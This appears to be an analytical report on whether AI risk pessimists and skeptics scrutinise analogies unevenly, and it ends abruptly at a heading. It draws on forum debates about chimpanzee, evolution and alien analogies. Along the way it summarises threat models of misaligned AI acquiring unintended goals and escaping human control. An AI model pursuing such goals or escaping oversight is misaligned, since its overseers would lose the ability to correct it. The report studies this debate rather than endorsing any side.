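# How often AI risk pessimists and skeptics apply double standards to analogies: the evidence

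## What counts as a double standard, and what a frequency requires

Pessimists, who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe, and skeptics, who doubt that it will, argue mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Both groups therefore compare these systems with existing things, such as nuclear weapons, aircraft, other species and spam. Each group often accuses the other of applying a double standard by scrutinizing the comparisons it dislikes more closely than the ones it likes. No published study appears to have directly measured how often either group does this.

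A direct measurement of double standards would have to record whether the same people test a welcome analogy as hard as an unwelcome one, and none of the nearest studies set out to do that. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used an ensemble of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements, with no separate category for analogies, and did not judge whether any premise was sound. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Her sample shows how scholars use one analogy, but not how each camp treats it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their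 agreement with nine statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board). *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects metaphors that the public uses for AI, from a computer to a fairy godmother.

### Analogies and the differences that matter

An analogy here means an argument, not just a figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: a source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target also has that feature or a similar one. Such premises can support the conclusion more or less strongly, but they never make it certain.

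In the AI debate the target is AI, as in these analogies from two of the podcast guests in the study by Koçak and colleagues, both computer scientists. Yann LeCun argued that a personal AI assistant will act like a spam filter and block other AI systems' attempts to manipulate its owner. The spam filter is the source, and the analogy is reassuring because its conclusion lowers the estimated risk. Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligent AI under control forever to building a perpetual motion machine, an alarming analogy because its conclusion raises the estimated risk.

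Differences between a spam filter and an AI bodyguard are easy to find, but a disanalogy is relevant only if it weakens the inference from one to the other. Spam arrives by email, for instance, while a manipulative AI might telephone. This does little harm to LeCun's inference, because a filter could presumably screen calls too. A relevant disanalogy is that a spam filter can miss a few messages every day and improve from its mistakes, whereas one successful manipulation of the right person might be enough. Yampolskiy's critics could similarly reply that perpetual motion violates a law of physics, while nobody has established a comparable law about controlling AI.

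Whether a difference is relevant depends on what the analogy is for. Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private firms do much of the research. The difficulty of detection matters a great deal if somebody argues that an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI, but hardly at all if they cite the 1940s only to show that governments once seriously discussed giving a decisive technology to an international body. Hatz argues more generally that several uses of the nuclear analogy do not depend on close similarity, and that a difference can itself be the lesson. So naming a difference is not enough to show that an analogy is flawed, and a count that treats every named difference as a flaw will be too high.

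### The camps and the charge

In this report, a risk pessimist is someone who assigns a substantial probability to an AI-caused catastrophe. Some studies call this group "concerned". A risk skeptic is someone who assigns it a very low probability, at least for this century. Many people fall between the two, so researchers have to decide where to draw the lines in any study.

A person applies a double standard when they hold one analogy to a test that they would not apply to an equally good analogy with the opposite conclusion. Suppose a skeptic rejects the perpetual motion comparison because nothing guarantees that a limit from physics carries over to software, but accepts the spam filter comparison without asking whether anything guarantees that the filters will keep up with the attackers. If the two arguments are equally good, the skeptic is applying a double standard. A pessimist can do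 the same in reverse.

The words "equally good" carry much of the weight. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a rubric for political slant that includes something very close, under the name "asymmetric skepticism": rigorous scrutiny for the claims on one side, acceptance at face value for the claims on the other. That definition leaves out the quality of the claims. Someone who scrutinises bad arguments hard and good arguments lightly could satisfy it and still be judging well. (Uneven scrutiny can have other innocent causes too, such as a difference in what is at stake if one is wrong.)

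Using many analogies is not in itself a double standard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rest the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on vague theory, parables and analogies. Even if that is true, showing a double standard would also require evidence of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat their opponents' analogies.

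Researchers can count how often each camp challenges analogies. A camp's scrutiny gap is the share of unwelcome analogies it challenges minus the share of welcome ones it challenges. For pessimists the unwelcome analogies are the reassuring ones, and for skeptics they are the alarming ones. A camp that challenges welcome and unwelcome analogies at the same rate has a gap of zero.

### Why a list of examples is not a frequency

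People who accuse others of applying double standards usually support the charge with examples. A critic might point out that a pessimist sneers at a comparison between AI and a household tool, then compares AI to an alien invasion a few pages later. Ten such examples would establish that double standards occur, but would provide almost no evidence of how often.

A frequency is a fraction, and the examples supply only the numerator. If the ten cases came from 20 occasions on which pessimists could have been inconsistent, the rate would be one in two, but if they came from 2,000, it would be one in 200. The denominator has to include the alarming analogies that pessimists challenged and the reassuring ones they left unchallenged, and a critic looking for inconsistency has no reason to record those.

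Even a scrupulous critic would have trouble counting the analogies that people let pass, because someone who finds a comparison fair and reads on produces no text to count. The comparison may still have changed that reader's mind, because people who map one case onto another carry further features of the source over to the target as candidate inferences, as *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes. Silence can mean that someone agreed, was bored, or never saw the analogy, and only the last case should be left out of the count. A tally therefore needs written rules about who had the opportunity to object.

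### A worked example

Suppose that somebody solves this problem and obtains complete counts for both camps, on the same set of analogies. The following figures are invented.

| Kind of analogy | Pessimists challenge | Skeptics challenge | A neutral judge finds a relevant flaw in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| Alarming | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Before we consider the last column, pessimists look worse than skeptics. They challenge 60% of the reassuring analogies and 20% of the alarming ones, a scrutiny gap of 40 points. Skeptics challenge 50% of the alarming ones and 25% of the reassuring ones, a gap of 25 points.

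The judge, who has no stake in the dispute, provides a neutral baseline, which is the share of each kind of analogy that has a relevant disanalogy. That share is 50% for reassuring analogies and 30% for alarming ones, so someone with even standards would challenge reassuring analogies more often, by 20 points. Pessimists challenge them more often by 40 points, which is 20 points above the baseline. Skeptics challenge alarming analogies more often by 25 points, when even standards would have them challenge those less often by 20, so their excess is 45 points. On the same counts, the skeptics' excess is now more than twice the pessimists'.

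The table also shows where each excess comes from. Pessimists challenge reassuring analogies 10 points too often and alarming ones 10 points too rarely. Skeptics challenge alarming analogies 20 points too often and reassuring ones 25 points too rarely, so more than half of their excess consists of objections they did not make, which a list of examples would not show.

The raw gaps, 40 and 25, add up to 65, and so do the adjusted ones, 20 and 45. The sum is the same for any baseline difference *b*, defined as the judge's flaw rate for reassuring analogies minus the rate for alarming ones. The pessimists' excess is 40 − *b* and the skeptics' excess is 25 + *b*, so *b* cancels when they are added. The sum measures how differently the camps treat the same material. They are 35 points apart on the reassuring analogies (60 against 25) and 30 points apart on the alarming ones (50 against 20).

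The counts therefore determine the sum, but how it is split between the camps depends entirely on *b*. If *b* is 7.5, the camps are equally at fault, with 32.5 points each. Pessimists are worse if *b* is lower, and skeptics are worse if it is higher. Counting challenges can show that the camps differ and that at least one of them must be 32.5 points or more away from even standards, but not which one.

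If each camp takes its own challenge rates to be correct and uses them to set *b*, each will attribute the entire excess to the other. Pessimists will set *b* at 60 minus 20, or 40, which makes their own excess zero and the skeptics' 65 points. Skeptics will set *b* at 25 minus 50, or minus 25, which makes their own excess zero and the pessimists' 65 points. Both camps could do this sincerely, and further counting would not change either camp's mind.

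### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The baselines cancel out only if both camps saw the same analogies. If pessimists mostly see crude reassurances on social media while skeptics mostly see careful, alarming arguments in academic papers, each camp needs its own baseline.

How readily people voice objections also affects the sum. Suppose, with the same neutral baseline, that pessimists voice every flaw they see, while skeptics, who are equally fair, voice only half. Pessimists will challenge 50% of the reassuring analogies and 30% of the alarming ones, a gap of 20 points. Skeptics will challenge 15% of the alarming analogies and 25% of the reassuring ones, a gap of minus 10. The sum is 10 points, although nobody has a double standard. A small sum is therefore weak evidence of a double standard, while a sum of 65 would be much harder to explain this way.

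A frequency also requires someone to judge how strong each analogy is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference, and there is not even a plausible candidate. Textbooks offer guidelines, but these can conflict. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, because they resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and so on. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we know too little about the properties that might matter. Neither had any obvious stake in the question. Analogies about future AI often combine a modest conclusion (this *could* happen) with a great deal of ignorance about the target, the two features that divided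 Stebbing and Mill, so disinterested judges can be expected to disagree about those analogies as well.

A comparison can still be possible without the exact value of *b*. In the invented example, we only need to know whether *b* is above or below 7.5. If a panel of judges gave answers between 10 and 30, skeptics would come out worse on every one of them, but answers ranging from 0 to 20 would not settle which group does worse.

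### How often, how strongly, how many

"Pessimists apply double standards" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. It can be a claim about the share of occasions on which members of the camp apply a test that they would have dropped for an equally good analogy with the opposite conclusion. It can be a claim about how strongly they do this, which a tally of challenges doesn't measure, because it counts a request for a small caveat on an unwelcome analogy the same as a rejection of the whole argument. Or it can be a claim about how many members of the camp do it at all.

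A camp-wide average cannot show the last of these. The pessimists in the table, who challenged 60% of reassuring analogies and 20% of alarming ones, might all behave alike, each with a gap of 40 points. But the averages would be the same if half of them challenged every reassuring analogy and a fifth of the alarming ones, while the other half challenged a fifth of each. Half of the members would then have a gap of 80 points and the rest would have none, and a skeptic who had argued only with the first group would badly misjudge the camp. Counting published challenges makes this worse, because it gives the most weight to the people who publish most. To separate the three claims, a study would have to record who made each challenge and how far it went, as well as how many challenges there were.

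## What each camp says about the other

Most of the accusations appear on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where people who fear AI argue with people who think the fear is overdone. Some accusers say pessimists are the worse offenders, some say skeptics are, and some say everybody does it. None of the accusers below offers a count. They rely on memory, general impressions and quotations they picked themselves, although a few of the quotations are informative.

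### Chimpanzees, golden retrievers and Google Maps

Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) makes the most detailed case against the pessimists. It starts with ten analogies from discussions of AI risk. Of the computer scientists he cites, Stuart Russell likened advanced AI to a superior alien species that we invite to be our slaves, and Geoffrey Hinton likened an AI takeover to nuclear war. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likened AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. Nate Soares likened AI training to evolution, which optimized apes to pass on their genes but produced humans who mostly think about other things. The other six analogies involve an octopus, an actress playing a part, the sorcerer's apprentice, a corporation, a summoning and the Terminator.

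Barnett thinks these analogies establish almost nothing about how real AIs will behave, while giving listeners the impression of a credible model, though he doesn't claim they are bad in every context. He may be right, but a list of alarming analogies cannot by itself show a double standard. A commenter on LessWrong complained that Barnett had taken the quotations out of context and should have picked examples from both sides.

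Later in the post, Barnett raises the charge of double standards. He writes that many proponents of AI risk "already seem quite happy to critique" analogies such as the anthropomorphic one (AI is like a person), "it's like a toaster" and "it's like Google Maps", and he asks whether they shouldn't apply the same rigor to their own. His main example is a podcast in which the host, Rob Wiblin, asked the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra which mental models of AI she found useful. She described people raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be cute and charming but could tear their faces off as an adult, however well they raise it. Wiblin then described the view of people who aren't worried, that AI is a tool we designed, and Cotra offered Google Maps as an example. She rejected the comparison because somebody thought about what Google Maps should look like and wrote the code, and nobody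 produces modern AI systems that way.

Barnett agrees with her about Google Maps but asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He admits the reason is hard to know, but finds it plausible that a golden retriever would have undermined her thesis.

This is better evidence than the list of ten, because it concerns one person in one conversation, and we can apply Cotra's test to both analogies. She rejected the Google Maps analogy because of how people made Google Maps. The same test counts against the chimpanzee analogy, because nobody makes a chimpanzee by training it on human writing and adjusting its brain whenever it gives a bad answer. This difference matters because the chimpanzee analogy is supposed to show that a good upbringing may leave an animal's nature unchanged, whereas training shapes whatever nature an AI has.

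Cotra's defenders had two replies. Chris Leong, commenting on Barnett's post, thought the podcast had done well to discuss several mental models, since doing so guards against bias. Barnett answered that the tool comparison was a weak version of the other side's view, and that well-informed optimists such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson do not hold it. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, had used the comparison in 2012. The second reply was that the golden retriever is the cherry-picked animal. Humans have domesticated a tiny minority of the species on Earth, so someone who picks a species without knowing the outcome will usually pick a wild one. Barnett responded that AI developers select their systems for good behavior, which looks much more like breeding dogs than like taking a random animal from nature.

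Whether Cotra applied a double standard depends on whether the fair comparison is with all animals or only with those that people have bred. If it is with all animals, the chimpanzee is the better analogy and she was right to prefer it, but if it is only with bred animals, she accepted a weak analogy. Her criticism of Google Maps doesn't count against her in either case, since Barnett endorses it. The remaining charge is that she didn't object to the chimpanzee analogy, and the judges disagree about whether she should have.

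Barnett offered a second pair of analogies when Leong doubted that pessimists were being selective. Pessimists like to compare AI training to human evolution when they argue that an AI might acquire goals its developers never intended, and Barnett asked why they don't compare it to what a human learns within a lifetime. He quoted Pope's objection that humans in the ancestral and modern environments are separate training runs, because each human learns afresh from their own surroundings. Pope rejects treating them as one system that evolution trained in the first environment and released into the second. Another commenter, RobertM, denied that either pair showed selective use, and two disputed pairs can show at most that it happens, not how often.

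### Half a memory

Barnett came closest to a claim about frequency in the LessWrong discussion of his post. He wrote that he generally gets "way more pushback", at least in places like LessWrong, when he compares future AIs to domesticated animals than he thinks he would get if he compared them to aliens. He accepted that each objection might be reasonable on its own, but said he was complaining that people raise them selectively.

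Barnett attributed this to his "admittedly unreliable memory", but only half of the comparison rests on memory. He remembers the pushback he got for likening AI to domesticated animals, while the pushback on aliens is what he thinks he would get, and he doesn't mention ever having made that analogy. Readers who know Barnett as a critic of the pessimists might also be more suspicious of an animal analogy from him than of the same analogy from someone else.

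Two people who argued with Barnett conceded a surprising amount. One suggested that some of the pushback was ordinary disagreement with his points, but said LessWrong also has partisans who downvote anything that doesn't sound gloomy enough. The other agreed with him about the asymmetry and attributed it to limited time and unequal stakes. Concessions from opponents deserve more weight than accusations, but these are only two people's impressions, and they don't cover how skeptics behave. They also come from a site where complaints about reassuring analogies are presumably easier to find than complaints about alarming ones.

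An automatically generated summary of *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an EA Forum post that collects analogies along with points for and against them, comes close to recommending uneven scrutiny. It advises people to scrutinize new analogies, "especially if expressing AI safety skepticism", because entrenched analogies can mislead policymakers. The summary may not represent the post fairly, since the post's own account of how analogies work doesn't favor either side. In its example, if governments regulate cigarettes because they may do more harm than good, and AI is sufficiently similar in the relevant ways, then governments should regulate AI too. A skeptic could use the same form of argument to argue against regulating AI.

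### Disanalogy on demand

A newer version of the charge is that pessimists can always find a difference when they need one. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) presents three exchanges in which someone offers a reason to think the risk is overstated and a pessimist replies that AI is different.

Skeptics argue that humans can control AIs because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia. Pessimists reply that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. Skeptics also see no reason to expect an AI to maximize anything single-mindedly, since humans and chimpanzees don't. Pessimists reply that a sufficiently intelligent system will find things to optimize and workarounds that we can't foresee. Finally, skeptics say that no firm is firing its programmers to buy more computing power, which suggests that AI isn't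 about to improve itself in a runaway loop. Pessimists answer that a system smarter than us will get around constraints that we think are binding.

AgentMa uses the term "disanalogy on demand" for describing a future system so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the arguer needs. AgentMa argues that no observation can then count against the premise, and blames this for the huge spread in risk estimates among people who share the same facts.

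If this is right, a count would show pessimists challenging nearly every reassuring analogy, however good, and a better analogy wouldn't help the skeptic. This claim is stronger and more testable than Barnett's, but the evidence for it is weaker. AgentMa wrote both sides of all three exchanges (with some help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model) and names nobody who has made any of the replies. The one long quotation, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how Russian revolutionaries argued intensely about questions that turned out not to matter much. It isn't evidence about how pessimists treat analogies, though it may be a good reason for humility about forecasts.

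The exchanges also show only half of a double standard. A pessimist who said that AI is too different from everything else for any precedent to be informative would be applying a consistent standard, though an unhelpful one. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the history of slavery for that reason and then cite evolution or chimpanzees. Some pessimists may well do this, but AgentMa doesn't give an example.

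Some of the differences are also relevant. Masters could keep control of enslaved people because those people were no more capable than their masters, so a large gap in capability weakens the inference to AI. The precedent is also disputed. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, another critique of the pessimists, claims that every historical attempt to dominate thinking beings "has produced rebellion or collapse", and recommends cooperating with intelligent machines instead of confining them. A pessimist who rejects AgentMa's reading of history could therefore be agreeing with another critic of pessimism.

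Vivek S, who replied to AgentMa, gave an example of a reasoned disanalogy. He accepts the history of other technologies as a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but not as evidence that AI will fail to automate all human cognitive labor. Electricity, television and the internet failed to do that, but he sees a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. One can dispute the mechanism, but somebody producing disanalogies on demand would have no reason to accept the historical comparison for either inference. A good way to test AgentMa's charge would be to ask pessimists in advance which precedents they would accept, and for which conclusions.

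### The same charge against skeptics

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter replied to Barnett that the selectivity "seems to go both ways", and pointed to *AI is Easy to Control*, an essay by Pope and Belrose. As the commenter describes it, one of the essay's main points is that aligning an AI (getting it to want what its developers want) is much like aligning a human, but easier because developers have full access to the AI's internal connections. "I don't see them putting much rigor into that analogy", the commenter wrote, and listed some differences that would make aligning an AI harder: an AI may not absorb our concepts as a child does, humans may be born with dispositions that make them easier to bring up well, and an AI might be vastly more intelligent and powerful than the people training it.

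This case against Pope and Belrose is about as strong as the one against Cotra, with the sides reversed. Pope examined the evolution analogy closely enough to ask whether ancient and modern humans count as a single training run. If the commenter's description is fair, he and Belrose then relied on the analogy to human upbringing after noting one difference, which favored their conclusion. The case depends on that description, which the commenter gives from memory ("afaict", or as far as I can tell) without quoting the essay.

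*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* questions what "human alignment" can teach us about AI. It objects that a human can harbor a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so one of Pope and Belrose's arguments about AI evidently fails for human brains. Belrose replied that she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and asked how anybody knew that it wasn't doing so. The analogy was therefore tested, but by an opponent. If each side leaves its favorite comparisons for the other to test, a public argument can be thorough even though every participant is one-sided.

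Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong user, made the same charge against Barnett. After urging people to rely less on analogies, Barnett had described a future he expects, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", fill human-shaped holes in it, share our concepts and befriend hundreds of millions of people. Ruthenis argued that this sounds reassuring only because it makes readers think of children, whom nobody expects to grow up wanting to kill everyone and who benefit from spending time with us. If the passage had first described AIs as incomprehensible alien minds, readers would have been alarmed to learn that they would be everywhere and constantly interacting with us. Ruthenis thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one because readers may mistake it for a technical argument.

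Barnett replied that he had presented the passage as a picture, not an argument, and he added a short paragraph to the post to make that clearer. His reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but he also called the picture "a straightforward extrapolation of current trends", and David Manheim objected under the post that this was reasoning by analogy "with extra steps". Ruthenis's example is hard to count. Barnett never says that AIs will be like children, so a tally of explicit analogies would miss the passage, and a tally of implied ones would depend on what each counter was reminded of. If skeptics tend to describe a familiar future while pessimists tell stories about aliens, counting only explicit analogies would make skeptics look as though they used fewer analogies than they do.

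Skeptics' comparisons of AI to everyday objects draw a related complaint. One participant in the discussion reminded the others that Yann LeCun had compared AI to ballpoint pens. LeCun has also compared an AI bodyguard to a spam filter. But the pen comparison is no stronger evidence of a double standard than Barnett's list of ten. To show a double standard, a critic would have to find LeCun rejecting an alarming analogy for a reason that applies equally to pens. For example, he might dismiss the comparison with nuclear weapons because bombs don't think, which is also true of pens.

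*AI is not normal technology* makes the charge against a more careful work, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their paper draws on past technological revolutions, especially how slowly and uncertainly people adopted the technologies. The response criticizes "somewhat twisted choices" in their comparisons. It also argues that although the effects of AI may well arrive gradually, a gradual change can still be different in kind from earlier ones, so gradualness doesn't make AI normal. This logical objection is more useful because a reader can assess it without deciding what motivated the choice of examples.

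### The quarrel over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Barnett and colleagues focus their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on its comparison between AI training and evolution. The book argues that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that it will be just as hard to predict what a powerful AI will want. The critics answer that natural selection can only act on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models by repeated small adjustments, acts on every connection in the network. They think human learning is a closer parallel because it also acts directly on the connections that determine behavior. For example, they say, a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to consider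 it immoral too.

On the EA Forum copy of the critique, one commenter defended the book by arguing that humans stopped having as many children as possible only once they had become highly capable, so a similar failure might not show up in today's weaker systems. Another defender thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction, since a *human* who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. On that view, the critics could be right about which analogy is closer without having shown that AI is safe.

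The critique contains an example of Yudkowsky and Soares treating two analogies differently for a reason that applies to only one of them. In the book, they accept the comparison with evolution but reject the comparison with cars and planes, which engineers made safer by trying them out and fixing what went wrong. Engineers will get only one try at a superintelligence, they argue, because a failure would kill everyone. That objection concerns whether people can recover from mistakes. It doesn't apply to the evolution analogy, which concerns whether training produces the goals that developers intended. Someone who only listed the two judgements side by side would wrongly record a double standard.

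The critics themselves provide a better example of a double standard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress in AI wouldn't help, because a person who tried to enslave dragons would eventually get roasted whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues call this "clearly flawed" because dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether it matters how fast they grow up. But shortly before, they had used an analogy to enhanced humans, who don't exist either. They argued that if people engineered their descendants to be smarter for many generations, the resulting humans could eventually defeat everyone else easily, but there would be many intermediate stages at which to notice and correct problems.

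The critics have a partial defense. Biologists know a good deal about humans and nothing about dragons, and the critics say their more important point is that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found problems and patched them. Still, they cited nonexistence as an objection to the analogy they disliked and didn't mention it for the one they liked. This is as clear a candidate for a double standard as any in the exchanges described here. The essay's first author had asked pessimists the year before to be as rigorous with their own analogies as with other people's.

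The same essay shows why a count can't classify analogies by their sources. The critics use Microsoft as an example of something too powerful to switch off like a tool but not powerful enough to take over the world, which suggests that AI will pass through a stage where people can still correct it. Cotra's remark about corporations, one of Barnett's ten, had made nearly the opposite point, that a thing made of human parts can pursue aims that aren't a simple average of what those humans want. Both arguments could be sound, even though corporations are reassuring in the first and alarming in the second.

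### "On all sides"

The commenter who asked Barnett for more balanced examples thought that optimists and pessimists both use analogies sometimes well and sometimes badly. The commenter was annoyed by people who police the source of an analogy without regard to the point it is used to make. For example, Belrose had recently compared language models to mattresses. The commenter thought it would be silly to object that one can't sleep on a language model, but said people make objections of that sort "all the time, on all sides".

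The claim that both camps apply double standards is the easiest to support, since one good example from each is enough. It is also the least informative about frequency, because it would be true if pessimists were inconsistent one time in 20 and skeptics one time in two, or the other way round.

Some people in these discussions were fairer than the charges predict. One commenter disagreed with Russell's and Wiblin's conclusions but defended their analogies, because Russell had said that AI was only "sort of like" an alien species and Wiblin had said "a little bit like" when he brought up the octopus. The same commenter applied this test to Yudkowsky's unseen actress and called it a terrible analogy because it had no such qualification. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, which treats AI as roughly a normal science like physics or biology, acknowledges a difference that weakens the comparison. AI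 has no equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples, so physical controls will work less well. The paper uses this difference to qualify its remedy but does not change its overall verdict. Without a count of such cases, we cannot say whether the chimpanzee and dragon examples are typical.

### Reference class tennis

In the argument about Cotra's chimpanzee, one side compares AI to a chimpanzee and the other compares it to a golden retriever. The first replies that most species are wild, and the second that AI developers select their systems as breeders select dogs. People on LessWrong and the EA Forum call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability, and each side keeps proposing the set that suits it. The term's origin is uncertain because people use it without crediting anyone.

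One forum user wrote that if you don't know whether to trust your own reasoning or someone else's, you might look at the historical record of similar disputes, but this won't settle the question if the two of you disagree about which disputes are similar. The phrase "reference class tennis" can also be used to dismiss criticism. One critic whose objections were dismissed this way replied that the label didn't fit, because the objections concerned specific claims in a specific post, and that hardly anybody had addressed them.

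A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post suggested that analogies and reference classes lie on one spectrum, and that a set of cases is a good reference class to the extent that it is hard to counter with a rival set. But people argue hardest when they care about the result, so this standard may measure how heated a topic is as well as how good the comparison is.

Analogy tennis, in which each side answers one analogy with another, is only weak evidence of double standards. Both sides may be applying the same rule, "choose the closest comparison", to different pictures of what AI will be. Someone who expects an AI to resemble today's chatbots will sincerely find the dog a closer comparison than the chimpanzee, while someone who expects an alien mind will find the opposite. Tennis also makes challenges harder to count, because people can reject an analogy by offering another without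 naming a disanalogy.

Barnett proposes searching for all the relevant examples in a reference class, including those that evoke the wrong image, before drawing conclusions about probabilities. A commenter replied that people would still have to choose the class, and could choose it for bad reasons. The commenter suggested calculating the estimate for a range of classes to see how much it changes, and thought Zach Freitas-Groff had done something similar in a prize-winning essay on AI takeover. Anyone who does this has to publish the results for unwelcome classes alongside those for welcome ones, so that readers can see whether the author treated the two differently.

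## Other explanations of uneven scrutiny

Pessimists and skeptics could challenge each other's analogies far more often than their own without applying a double standard. One side's analogies may be worse. People with little time may answer only the arguments whose conclusions they think are wrong. A camp may apply the same rule to both sides' analogies, and that rule may happen to favor its own. A reader may also suspect an argument because its conclusion is implausible. Any of these could explain part of the gap in either camp, though some justify it better than others.

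### One side's analogies may be worse

A fair reader will challenge one side's analogies more often if those analogies have more relevant flaws, as in the worked example. Nobody appears to have asked a neutral judge to compare real analogies from the two sides, but people in both camps have given reasons to expect the other side's analogies to have more flaws.

Skeptics such as Barnett and colleagues complain that pessimists use analogies where they should have evidence. A loose analogy may do little harm when it only illustrates a measured result, but it does much more when the whole argument depends on it. If arguments depend entirely on alarming analogies more often than on other analogies, a fair judge will find more relevant disanalogies among the alarming ones.

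One commenter on Barnett's earlier post gave a reason to scrutinize comparisons with today's language models more than comparisons with aliens. The commenter argued that everyone knows we know nothing about aliens, who might be friendly, hostile or indifferent, so comparing AI to them is unlikely to leave anybody with a detailed and false model of AI. Comparing it to today's language models is riskier because the comparison feels natural, and readers may assume that whatever keeps current systems reasonably safe will keep working. Barnett replied that the word "alien" often does evoke something specific, such as a Hollywood species bent on extermination. Researchers could test this by asking readers what they expect from AI after reading each comparison.

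The two sides may also differ in how much they try to prove with their analogies. Barnett accepts using the chimpanzee analogy to show that misalignment (an AI with goals its developers didn't intend) is logically possible, but objects to using it to show that misalignment is plausible. Another commenter answered that seven of the ten people Barnett had quoted put the probability of doom at 50% or less, so they only needed to show plausibility. The commenter added that what one person considers only logically possible, another considers plausible.

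One chimpanzee that mauls its owner is enough to show that a good upbringing can fail, but showing that a good upbringing will work takes more than one gentle dog. If people usually use alarming analogies to argue that something *could* go wrong, and reassuring ones to argue that it *won't*, a fair judge would accept more of the alarming ones because they support a weaker claim. This doesn't justify pessimists' leniency toward their own analogies if they go on to cite the chimpanzee as a reason to think catastrophe likely. Skeptics can also defend their leniency this way when they argue only that AI might turn out to be controllable.

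### Silence is not agreement

The commenter who agreed with Barnett about uneven pushback on LessWrong thought the same was true everywhere. People have limited time, and they get more out of correcting a bad argument if they also think its conclusion is wrong, so a bad argument for a popular conclusion attracts less criticism than one for an unpopular conclusion. The commenter admitted that this wasn't ideal, but warned against treating a lack of pushback as a strong sign that people accept the reasoning.

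*Conflicted on AI Politics*, a forum post by somebody who quit a job to work on the dangers of AI, describes the temptation to stay silent about allies' weak arguments. The writer finds several popular objections to AI unconvincing, such as those that overstate its energy and water use or compare an AI's typical judgement with a human's best. But the critics who make these objections also want AI to slow down, and political movements usually need allies with very different values. For now the writer still objects to arguments that seem wrong, but tries to be less adversarial. One reply suggested that there were easier ways to improve decisions than persuading someone who already roughly agrees on what to do. If most people follow that advice, a tally of published objections will show a large scrutiny gap even if everybody sees the flaws on their own side.

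The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, treats how long to spend on an argument as a practical question. Someone with a flight to catch can reasonably stop thinking about it. He also points out that scientists put much more effort into explaining anomalies than into finding new explanations for results their theory already covers, and he doesn't think this is unreasonable. Kevin Dorst, another philosopher, similarly argues in MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* that people move in opposite directions because they look for flaws in different places, and that this can be reasonable.

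However, a busy pessimist may notice that the chimpanzee analogy is weak and not bother to say so, or may never check it. The one who noticed has held both sides to the same standard, but the one who never checked has skipped a test they would have applied to an equally good reassuring analogy. That is a double standard by the definition used here, however sensible the reason. People who search for flaws only in unwelcome arguments will find flaws only there, and Kelly thinks that anyone who knows this should become less confident of the beliefs that benefited.

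The LessWrong commenter's other excuse was that the stakes are unequal. If the world acts on a false alarm, it delays a valuable technology, loses a great deal and somewhat increases the risk of extinction, but if it acts on false reassurance, "we're dead". Missing a flaw in a reassuring analogy would then do more harm than missing one in an alarming analogy.

Unequal stakes excuse uneven scrutiny by pessimists better than by skeptics. A skeptic who agreed that wrongly trusting a reassuring analogy would do more harm than wrongly trusting an alarming one would also have a reason to check reassuring analogies harder. That should shrink or even reverse skeptics' tendency to check alarming analogies harder. Unequal stakes could explain a skeptic's attacks on alarming analogies only if the skeptic saw the stakes differently, perhaps because many people would die during a long delay whom AI-assisted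 medicine could have saved.

Researchers can ask people to judge every argument to see how much of a gap in scrutiny comes from people staying silent about some arguments. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, did this with 124 students and six issues, including abortion, climate change and school uniforms. Each student rated six arguments on each of three issues. The arguments were all in favor on one issue, all against on another and evenly mixed on the third. The more the students supported a position, the higher they rated the arguments for it and the lower they rated the arguments against it. The pattern was much the same whether they saw one side or both.

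The students rated every argument, so the unevenness that remained can't come from leaving arguments out for lack of time. It also can't come from one side's arguments being worse, because supporters and opponents rated the same ones. But a student can rate an argument quickly without looking for flaws, and people who argue about AI for a living may behave differently from students earning course credit.

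### One rule for everybody

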